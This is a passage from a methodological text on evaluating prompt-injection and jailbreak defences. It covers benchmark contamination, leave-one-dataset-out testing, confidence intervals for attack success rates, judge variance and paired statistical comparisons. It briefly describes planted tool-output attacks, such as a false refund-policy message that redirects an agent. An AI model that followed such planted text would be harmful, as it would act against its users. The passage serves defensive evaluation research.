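Liu calls the search results a lower bound because an exact search misses paraphrases, new attacks made from the same template and any data the developers did not publish. Researchers who train general language models have broader methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check for meaning can catch a close paraphrase.

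This kind of search cannot determine how much similarity is too much. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes training on related tasks, which it regards as legitimate, from training on the test questions. That rule is sensible for deciding whether someone has cheated, but it is not enough for comparing defences. PIGuard's training on BIPIA would count mostly as related, yet it gave PIGuard a large advantage over detectors without such training.

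### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A developer can measure the effect of familiarity directly by withholding a whole dataset from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for detectors built as probes on four language models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts include jailbreaks, injections, plainly harmful requests and harmless text such as business emails.

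The usual procedure, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets and splits the mixture into five parts. A detector trains on four parts and is tested on the fifth, so it has already seen examples from every dataset in its test. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the detector trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on the one left out. For datasets D₁ to D_K, the score on dataset i is

score_i = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

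where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained without Dᵢ, and M is whatever measure the evaluator has chosen. The procedure then repeats for each dataset in turn. Fomin merged two closely related datasets first, which left 17 rounds.

Fomin's main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across the four models, cross-validation inflated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The effect on accuracy varied much more between datasets. When the probe had not trained on a dataset, accuracy fell from 97.9% on the official test split to 96.7% for one dataset, and from 94.5% to 69.1% for another.

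Many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset each one came from. A simple classifier using the same internal activity as the probes identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by treating business emails as harmless, but it would then miss attacks written as business emails.

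Some of the inflation figure may come from the way Fomin pooled scores rather than from unfamiliar data. Fomin calculated the leave-one-dataset-out AUC by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose best thresholds varied widely. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, pooling them lowers the AUC even when each probe separates attacks from harmless prompts well.

Other features of the test make it too easy. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, and those copies stay in training when one dataset is left out. Datasets can also be very similar, and leaving one out is a poor test of unfamiliar attacks if a similar one remains in training. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe correctly classified 71.1% of their harmful requests, but only 44.6% when both were withheld. Fomin also points out that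 the method measures performance on unfamiliar data, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

*Gate AI* (2026) evaluates a commercial-style detection system on 16 public benchmarks. Biswas notes that the paper combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with the removal of duplicates across datasets. This handles exact copies but not near-duplicates.

When two defences are compared, both should train on the same remaining datasets in each round. This requires one training run per dataset for each method, which takes very little compute for a probe but a lot for a large model. Developers with little computing power could withhold only the datasets that appear in their main results. Retraining PIGuard once without its 1,116 BIPIA inputs would show how much of the 95.1% depends on them, and Li and Liu have released everything needed to do this.

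### Rescoring without the contaminated items

An easier remedy is to keep the trained model and remove from the test any item that was in its training data. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, did this for a small Russian and English model that screens prompts and replies. They searched its training text for exact matches with items from nearly all their test sets, and for test items that shared most of their word sequences with a training text. They checked the search by putting known test items into it and confirming that it found them.

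Four test sets overlapped noticeably with the training data: 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0 (a general safety benchmark), 10.0% of the S-Eval attack set and 3.2% of ToxicChat. The Russian set overlapped because the team had trained on its source.

Most scores barely changed after the removals. On Aegis-2.0, removing 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and removing every prompt with at least half its text in the training data lowered it to 0.809. The largest change was on S-Eval, where all the overlap was in one family of jailbreaks. The model caught 99.6% of that family, and removing it lowered the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 78.4%. This drop is hard to interpret, because the family may have been easy for any detector.

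On the Russian injection set, the model missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so no removal could change the score much. Oblakov and colleagues rightly do not take this stability as reassurance, and say the 99.9% is not an independent estimate of how the model would do on new attacks.

Rescoring a model without the test items it trained on shows whether it did better on those items than on the rest. It does not undo what the model learned from them, which may have helped just as much on similar items still in the test. PIGuard's score on BIPIA fell by less than three points when Liu left out the half of the attacks that PIGuard had trained on, but the remaining score was still a product of training on BIPIA. A small change after rescoring can mean that the overlap was harmless or that it raised scores across the whole test. Retraining without the overlapping data would distinguish the two.

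The audit has other gaps. The search works within one language, so it found an overlap of only 0.07% in an English translation of the Russian injection set. Oblakov and colleagues rescored their own model but none of the 34 rivals in their comparison, so the corrected figures cannot be used to rank the models. They also withheld the training data, so nobody outside the team can repeat the search. Even so, readers learn far more from these overlap figures than from most papers, which report none.

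### When a defence comes with its own dataset

The best way to account for a new dataset is to retrain the baselines on it, but this is often impossible. Li and Liu could not retrain the rival models in the original way because the developers had published the finished models but not the training details. They reported intermediate versions of their own detector instead.

| Detector | Average accuracy |
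|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, as released | 63.81% |
| Same-sized model, ordinary training on the public datasets | 74.64% |
| PIGuard, with the generated examples and the new method | 83.48% |

PIGuard already had more than half of its lead after ordinary training on the public datasets, though differences in the training recipe may explain some of that part. The rest came from a new method that also adds data. It finds single words that the model wrongly flags, generates about 1,000 harmless sentences containing them, and retrains the model with these added. This raised accuracy by 23.0 points on NotInject and by 3.3 points, from 87.86% to 91.15%, on PINT's difficult harmless prompts, which Li and Liu did not write. PINT left less room for improvement, but the smaller gain is the safer guide to how the method would perform elsewhere.

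Sometimes retraining a baseline would leave nothing to compare. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) released a benchmark with training and test splits, along with detectors fine-tuned on the training split. At a 1% false-positive rate, their detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model, caught 43.2% of the injections in the test split, compared with 20.4% for PIGuard, which is built on the same model, and 2.0% for ProtectAI v2. Because they used ordinary fine-tuning, retraining ProtectAI v2's underlying model on their data would have produced roughly their own detector. The results therefore compare training sets, and Jacob and colleagues credit their detector's higher score to their data curation.

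They also took more care than most to avoid overlap between training and test data. As far as they could establish, none of the test data appeared in the training sets of PIGuard, ProtectAI or the first Prompt Guard, and they worded their own attacks differently in the training and test splits. But they used the same four attack recipes to generate injections for both splits, so the new detectors had trained on the kinds of attack used in the test, while the rivals may not have.

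A retrained baseline should get the same kind and amount of new data as the defence it is compared with. The largest PromptShield detector caught 62.0% of injections after training on 1,000 examples and 94.8% after 20,000. A baseline retrained on a small sample would lose by a wide margin even if its method were just as good.

Retraining defences on one dataset can favour the method designed alongside that dataset. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses a similar problem with general language models, where evaluators give every model the same training before testing it. A model can perform very differently depending on which training set they choose. Developers of a defence can guard against this by also training their method on an older public dataset. This completes the same two-by-two comparison that separates the effect of a training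 method from the effect of extra images.

If the baselines cannot be retrained, the paper should report the combined gain of the new method and new dataset over the old detector as released. This result is useful to someone choosing a detector to install, but it does not show that the new method itself is better, and the abstract should not claim that it is.

### Models with undisclosed training data

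For most released detectors, only the developers know what the training set contained, so a budget can only list it as "undisclosed", not as "none". The same applies to the general language models from which developers build detectors. The biggest unmodelled risk that *Gate AI* identifies is that its underlying models may have already seen the public benchmarks. Detectors built on the same model share this risk, though their later training may bring out what that model learned to different degrees.

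Scores are weak evidence of what the missing data contained, because a sudden drop on a new test has several possible causes. Neves and colleagues found that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on 50 generated prompts that may resemble public attacks, and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They take this as evidence of memorisation. But the JailbreakBench set tests for harmful requests, and ProtectAI v2 is meant to detect injections. In Fomin's tests, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plainly harmful requests, so it could have scored zero on JailbreakBench without having memorised anything.

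Dates are more reliable evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Liu's judges, cannot have learned AgentDojo's injections from the benchmark, because its training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo appeared. It detected 55.3% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Evaluators can test a closed detector the same way by using attacks written after its release, as *Gate AI* recommends for its own follow-up. These attacks should also differ in form from earlier ones, since a new attack made from an old template may closely resemble the detector's training data.

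New test cases ensure that neither defence has trained on the answers, but a closed detector that scores higher on them may still do so because it was trained on more data.

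## The uncertainty in one attack success rate

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 attack prompts against a defended language model and 28 succeed, giving a measured attack success rate of 14%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind might give 12% or 17% with no change in the defence. A confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation. In this example, a 95% interval runs from 9.9% to 19.5%.

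### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular range it produced. If many evaluators each drew 200 prompts from the same population and calculated an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that a 95% Bayesian credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. People often misread the confidence interval of 9.9% to 19.5% this way. A credible interval also needs a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the credible interval here is also 9.9% to 19.5%, so the misreading does no harm. It can mislead when there is other evidence. For example, if ten earlier tests of the same defence all gave rates near 5%, the true rate is probably below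 9.9%.

If the test were repeated with a second set of 200 prompts, the measured rate would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because the second set has its own sampling error.

The "true rate" is the success rate the evaluator would find by running the same attack on the whole population of prompts. A stronger attack would have a higher true rate, so 19.5% is not a limit on what attackers can achieve.

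### Normal, Wilson and exact intervals

Write n for the number of test cases and p̂ for the measured rate. The most common formula is the normal interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 28 successes in 200, the standard error is 2.45 percentage points and the interval is 9.2% to 18.8%.

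The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, using the standard error that p itself implies. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives the 9.9% to 19.5% interval above, which is about as wide as the normal interval but sits slightly higher. Below 50%, measured rates scatter more when the true rate is higher, so a true rate five points above the measurement is more consistent with the data than one five points below.

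The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which 28 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 28 or fewer would. This gives an interval of 9.5% to 19.6%. If the cases are independent, the method covers the true rate at least 95% of the time for any sample size, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

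The choice matters much more when a defence stops every attack. With 0 successes in 100, the standard error in the normal formula is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved the defence perfect. The exact upper limit is the rate p at which 100 straight failures would happen 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p = 3.6%

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 3.7%, so the defence could still fail against about one attack in 27. To get the upper limit of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval below 1%, an evaluator would need 368 attacks without a success.

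Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 cases, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse near the ends of the scale, where good defences tend to be. If the true rate is 2%, an evaluator with 100 prompts will see no successes 13% of the time, and the normal interval will then have zero width and miss the true rate. The simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases with replacement, also did poorly on small samples. It also gives a zero-width interval when every attack fails, since resampling 100 failed attacks can only give 100 failed attacks.

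*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal formula. The disagreement is mostly about small samples, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for tests with thousands of cases. For 28 in 200, it differs from Wilson by less than a percentage point at each end. Wilson is just as easy to run, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single yes-or-no rate. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates both the Wilson and exact intervals.

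### Sample size

Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the width takes four times as many prompts. At a measured rate of 14%, 50 prompts would give a Wilson interval of 7.0% to 26.2%, and 1,000 would give 12.0% to 16.3%.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, measured how the uncertainty in an attack success rate depends on the number of questions. They tested ten jailbreak methods on five language models using 200 harmful questions, then resampled the results at sizes from 10 to 200 questions, 1,000 times for each size. The 95% interval narrowed quickly up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that. At 200 questions, its width averaged 6.21 points. They consider this sufficient because the methods they compare usually differ by more than ten points.

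Using 200 questions is reasonable for detecting gaps of ten points, but the flattening curve is not a reason to stop there. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the curve flattens along its whole length. Going from 100 questions to 200 narrows the interval by 29%, and so does going from 200 to 400. Whether 200 is enough depends only on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect.

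The 6.21-point width also doesn't apply to ordinary attack success rates, because GuidedBench gives partial credit. Each question has a list of key points, 4.3 on average, and a response's score is the share of them it contains. Partial scores vary less than yes-or-no results with the same average. A yes-or-no rate on 200 questions would have an interval this narrow only if it was about 5% or lower, or about 95% or higher. At 14%, the interval would be 9.6 points wide.

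### Which sources of variation the interval covers

The choice of prompts is only one source of variation in an attack success rate. The table lists the main sources, and whether a confidence interval calculated from the scatter between test cases includes each one.

| Source | Example | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The evaluator draws 200 other prompts | Yes |
| The attack's randomness | The attack's search starts from another random point | Only if each case has its own search |
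| The model's answers | The model refuses a prompt once and complies the next time | Yes, if it answers each case separately |
| The judge | The judge misreads one response | Yes |
| The judge | The evaluator picks a stricter judge | No |
| The training run | The developer retrains the defence with another random seed | No |

Random choices made separately for each case add to the scatter between cases, so the confidence interval includes their effect. A random choice made once for all cases raises or lowers all the results together without adding to the scatter, so the interval doesn't include its effect. Suppose an attack program searches for a phrase that makes the model comply. If it finds a new phrase for each prompt, 200 prompts test 200 phrases. If it finds one phrase and adds it to every prompt, they test only that phrase, and the evaluator can't tell how well another search would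 have done, however many prompts there are.

### Question noise and answer noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. For an attack, let p(x) be the probability that it succeeds on prompt x. The variance of a single result is then

Var[ p(x) ] + E[ p(x)(1 − p(x)) ]

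where both terms range over the population of prompts. The first term is question noise, which exists because some prompts work better than others. The second is answer noise, which exists because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time.

Two defences with the same 14% attack success rate can differ in how much that rate varies between repeated tests. Against one, 28 of the 200 prompts always succeed and the other 172 never do. Against the other, every prompt succeeds 14% of the time. The total variance is 0.12 in both cases, so one run of the test gives the same interval. But repeating the test with the same prompts would give exactly 14% every time for the first defence, while the second defence's rate would typically move by about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging several answers per prompt would reduce the second defence's uncertainty but not the first's.

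For that reason, the spread between repeated runs is a poor substitute for an interval over test cases. This spread would be zero for the first defence. Some well-known benchmarks report only this spread, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks that Messing (2026) reanalysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to them, they overlap for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

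Evaluators sometimes make results repeatable by setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This removes answer noise but can add as much question noise. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At normal temperature, a third of the variance is question noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so all the variance is question noise, but the total is unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was similar. A jailbreak test at temperature zero therefore needs about as many prompts as one at normal temperature, and the model it tests may behave differently from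 the one people use.

Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that answer noise usually contributed more than question noise to the difference between two models. These benchmarks all test whether answers are correct, so attack success may follow a different pattern, particularly if a defended model refuses most prompts every time.

To measure answer noise, an evaluator should keep the result for every prompt in every run. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 questions, estimating the noise from the five overall scores instead of the individual results makes the variance of the estimate 500 times as large.

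### Paraphrases and the unit of resampling

All three formulas assume that the test cases are independent. The prompts in jailbreak test sets often aren't, because the people who make the sets write several prompts for each of a small number of harmful behaviours, such as forging a document. Suppose the 200 prompts are ten paraphrases of each of 20 behaviours. If nine paraphrases about forgery have succeeded, the tenth probably will too, so running it adds little information.

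Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ is 1 if prompt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, s̄ is the overall success rate, and the sum runs over every pair of different prompts in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When two prompts in a group both succeed or both fail, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive, which raises the standard error. If results within groups are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

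With groups of equal size m and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 prompts carry as much information as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 14% then runs from about 6% to 29%, more than twice as wide as it would be for 200 independent prompts.

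Writing more paraphrases would hardly help. With 100 paraphrases for each behaviour, the evaluator would have 2,000 prompts, which together would be about as informative as 40 independent ones. Spreading the original 200 prompts over 40 behaviours, with five paraphrases each, would make them about as informative as 67 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the effect of clustering varies widely. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three language tests. The clustered ones were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. MGSM's groups of ten resemble the groups of paraphrases, and its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. With that correlation, the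 200 prompts would give the same precision as a little under 60 independent prompts.

Clustered standard errors can still be too small when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them contained the true rate too rarely on small test sets, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. With 20 behaviours, even the wider interval may be somewhat too narrow.

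Another approach is to resample whole groups, treating each group as an independent draw. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, using sets of 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan resampled the 30 questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together, rather than resampling the 180 prompts individually. For a set of harmful requests that had no paraphrases, Kaplan resampled the individual requests.

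The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim covers harmful behaviours in general, the analyst should resample the 20 behaviours, since they are a sample. In the example, this gives a margin of roughly 11 points either way. A company that forbids exactly these 20 behaviours might only want to know how its defence handles new wordings of them. The analyst can then keep the behaviours fixed and resample paraphrases within each, which gives about 3.4 points. Treating all 200 prompts as independent gives 4.8 points, which is wrong for both claims.

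Prompt-injection tests raise the same question, because the independent unit may be the attack string rather than the tool output. Liu's τ-bench test included nine attacks that were new to PIGuard. For a claim about unfamiliar attacks in general, these could count as little more than nine independent cases, however many tool outputs contained them.

### The choice of judge

An ordinary standard error also leaves out settings that the evaluator fixed for the whole test, such as the judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing estimated how much they matter by varying them. In the safety test, four language models answered prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering twelve kinds of hazard. Three judge models then scored 141 responses under five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments. A statistical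 model split the variance of the overall rate into parts:

Var(rate) = response variance/N + instruction variance/V + judge variance/M + combined effects

N, V and M are the numbers of responses, instruction versions and judges. The combined effects include cases where one judge is stricter than the others on particular responses. Adding responses reduces the first part but not the second or third.

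In the first version of the paper, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% too small, so confidence intervals would have to be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. In the current version, they are 53 to 70% too small for the safety test and a test on political ideology, which would require intervals 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide. The choice of judge was the largest source of variance in the safety test, at 43.8% in the first version, while the wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Averaging over the three judges reduced the standard error by 38%.

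Larger samples make the problem worse, because the interval keeps narrowing around the result for one judge. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing used language models as judges instead, and treated the average over all three judges and five instruction versions as the true value. Intervals from a single judge and version had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

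These results don't justify tripling every published interval. The estimate of judge variance comes from only three judges, and three others might agree more or less closely. The usual formula also understates the uncertainty by a smaller factor in a small test, because the part it does measure is larger. However, Messing counted the 141 responses as separate items, though they came from only 36 prompts. If responses to the same prompt tend to get the same verdict, the uncertainty is even larger.

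Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model under test and little from the judge. This is compatible with Messing's apparently opposite finding because the two measured different quantities. Kaplan measured how much a model changed, with the same judge before and after, so the judge's constant strictness cancelled out. It doesn't cancel when measuring the level of a single rate, as Messing did. The judge's strictness therefore matters to someone who wants to know whether a defence's attack success rate is really 14%.

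This uncertainty remains even with human judges. Huang and colleagues had two experts label 700 examples from their jailbreak tests, and the experts disagreed on 6.6% of them. If the same expert were stricter in every disagreement, the attack success rates calculated from their labels would differ by 6.6 points, more than the 4.8-point sampling margin for 200 prompts.

### Training runs

A confidence interval computed over test cases applies to one trained model. Retraining the same defence with another random seed usually gives a slightly different score. Papers often report this variation as a standard deviation over several seeds, with every model tested on the same cases.

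The interval over test cases shows how much this model's rate might change on new cases, and the standard deviation over seeds shows how much the rate on these cases might change for a model trained with a different seed. Either can be large when the other is small.

The CIFAR-10 baseline of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without generated images, has a robust accuracy of 54.44%. The standard error from the choice of test images is 0.50 points, and the standard deviation over ten training runs is 0.39 points. For a claim about how one new run would do on new images, the two combine to about √(0.50² + 0.39²) = 0.63 points. A paper that reported only the variation between training runs would leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

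Training more models mainly reduces the error from the seeds. Averaging ten runs cuts that standard error to 0.39/√10 = 0.12 points, but all ten models were tested on the same images, so most of the 0.50-point standard error from the sample of images remains. If a paper reports "54.4 ± 0.1" on this basis, the ± 0.1 covers only the uncertainty in the average score on those particular images.

Wang tested whether variation between seeds could substitute for sampling error by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds added no more variation than question sampling, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on NQ, a question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, so neither seed variation nor sampling error can be calculated from the other.

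Estimates of the standard deviation from a handful of seeds are also very imprecise. With three runs and roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

Training variation matters most for defences that either work or fail outright, as backdoor removal often does. Suppose a repaired CIFAR-10 model assigns 2% of 9,000 triggered images to the attacker's class. The Wilson interval, 1.7% to 2.3%, is precise for that model, but it gives almost no information about whether the repair would work on another backdoored model, because only one model was tested. In the *TARE* study, fine-tuning on all the clean data removed the backdoor in all ten runs. If those runs count as independent trials, the exact interval for the failure rate still extends to 31%.

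A paper should therefore state whether each "±" describes variation between test cases or between training runs.

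## Paired comparisons and the paired bootstrap

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 200 jailbreak prompts against two defences, A and B. Of these, 40 succeed against A and 28 against B, including 20 that succeed against both. The attack success rates are 20% and 14%, so B looks better by 6 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the rates as results from two separate tests, the 95% confidence interval for B's improvement runs from −1.3 to 13.3 points, which includes zero. Comparing the defences prompt by prompt narrows the interval to between 0.9 and 11.1 points, which excludes zero.

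### The variance of a difference

Let aᵢ be 1 if prompt i succeeds against A and 0 if it fails, and let bᵢ be the same for B. The difference aᵢ − bᵢ is 1 on the 20 prompts that succeed only against A, −1 on the 8 that succeed only against B, and 0 on the other 172. Its average over all 200 prompts is (20 − 8)/200 = 0.06, which is the 6-point gain.

On each prompt, this difference departs from its average by (aᵢ − ā) − (bᵢ − b̄), where ā and b̄ are the two success rates. Squaring that gives

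(aᵢ − ā)² + (bᵢ − b̄)² − 2(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

and averaging over the prompts gives

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when the same prompts tend to succeed against both defences. If an evaluator tests A and B on separate samples of prompts, there is no covariance to subtract, so the variance is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.2804. The standard error is √(0.2804/200), or 3.74 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.74, or −1.3 to 13.3 points.

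When both defences are tested on the same prompts, the covariance is the share of prompts that succeed against both minus the share expected if the results were unrelated, which is 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.072. Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance to 0.2804 − 0.144 = 0.1364. The standard error falls to 2.61 points, and the confidence interval for the difference is 0.9 to 11.1 points. To get the same precision from separate samples, the evaluator would need about 411 prompts for each defence.

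There is a shorter route to the paired standard error. If the defences give different results on a share q of the n prompts, and the measured gain is Δ̂, then

SE = √( (q − Δ̂²) / n )

Here q is (20 + 8)/200, or 0.14. In the next table, the rates stay at 20% and 14%, and only the number of prompts that succeed against both defences changes.

| Succeed against both | Only against A | Only against B | Correlation | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
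|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 28 | −0.20 | −2.0 to 14.0 |
| 6 | 34 | 22 | 0.01 | −1.3 to 13.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.9 to 11.1 |
| 28 | 12 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.7 to 9.3 |

If a paper reports only the two rates, its results could match any row, so a reader can't tell whether the gain is clear or doubtful.

Miller writes the paired standard error in terms of the correlation r between the two sets of results:

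SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

When SE_A and SE_B are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction r, the correlation between the two models' scores. Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half. Miller calls the reduction "free" because even unrelated models tend to do worse on the same questions, and recommends reporting the difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models are tested on the same questions.

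Pairing cancels only the variation that the two defences share. When a model's answers are partly random, the randomness in the results against defence A is independent of the randomness against defence B, so pairing does not cancel it. If every prompt has the same 14% chance of success against both defences, the two sets of results are uncorrelated and pairing has no benefit. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the randomness and so raises the correlation, provided that some prompts are more effective than others.

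### Overlapping intervals

The Wilson interval for attack success rate is 15.0% to 26.1% for A and 9.9% to 19.5% for B. The paired interval for the same results excludes zero, even though these two intervals overlap, which readers often take to mean that there is no real difference.

Two normal intervals don't overlap only if the gap between the rates exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 10.4 points here. The unpaired interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 7.3 points, and the paired interval once it exceeds 5.1. Requiring no overlap is too strict because it guards against A's estimated rate being far too high while B's is far too low, which rarely happens. But if two normal intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference always excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed SE_A + SE_B.

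Two separate confidence intervals can overlap almost completely even when the paired difference is clear. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for tool-using agents against planted text that tampers with the agent's current task, such as a buyer's message citing a false refund policy. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time (95% interval 13.3% to 21.1%). With Spotlighting, which marks tool output so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, they succeeded 15.6% of the time (12.0% to 19.4%). The paired reduction was 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.3. An interval calculated from the two separate intervals alone would run from roughly −4.0 to 6.8 points, about six times as wide.

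### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It ignores the prompts on which the defences agree, and uses only the discordant ones, where one defence held and the other failed. If A and B were equally good, each of the 28 discordant prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

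p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses) = 2 × 0.0178 = 0.036

An unpaired test of the same two rates gives about 0.11.

A paper should give the interval as well as the p-value, because the p-value does not measure the size of the gain. A split of 20 to 8 gives p = 0.036 whether the test has 200 prompts or 20,000, but the gain is 6 points with 200 prompts and only 0.06 points with 20,000. The test also cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant prompts. Five that all favour B give p = 0.063, and six give 0.031.

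### The paired bootstrap step by step

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and simulates new test sets by resampling from it. In 2004, Philipp Koehn proposed a paired version for comparing machine-translation systems. BLEU, the standard translation score, has no simple formula for its standard error because it is not an average over sentences.

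For the 200 prompts, the procedure is:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt and one column for each defence's result.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, returning each row to the table before the next draw. Some prompts will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Calculate both attack success rates on the drawn rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 differences.
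5. Sort the differences and take the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends of the 95% interval.

Each row holds the results for both A and B on one prompt, so resampling rows preserves the pairing. Resampling A's and B's results separately would give the unpaired interval.

Taking the ends directly from the sorted list gives a percentile interval, which here is about 1.0 to 11.0 points. The ends vary from run to run by about 0.07 points with 10,000 draws and 0.2 with 1,000. Extra draws reduce only this variation, because they add no information about the prompts.

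A bias-corrected interval adjusts for having more than half of the resampled differences on one side of the measured difference. The analyst finds the share that fall below the measured difference and converts it to a normal score z₀. The ends of the interval are the percentiles Φ(2z₀ − 1.96) and Φ(2z₀ + 1.96), where Φ converts a normal score back to a share. If 46% of the resampled differences fall below the measured one, z₀ is −0.10, and the ends move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 1.5th and 96.1st. A later version, BCa, also allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. For a simple difference in rates on 200 prompts, neither correction changes the interval much.

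Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. That is right for this example, since the formula gives almost the same interval without 10,000 draws. The bootstrap is more useful for results such as "B cuts attack success by 30%", which is calculated from a ratio (1 − 28/40). The interval for that reduction is wide, roughly 5% to 49%.

The paired bootstrap is also useful for comparing two detectors, because its interval can include the uncertainty in their thresholds, which no simple formula captures. In every draw, the analyst resamples the harmless inputs along with the attacks and resets both detectors' thresholds.

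### Where the bootstrap fails

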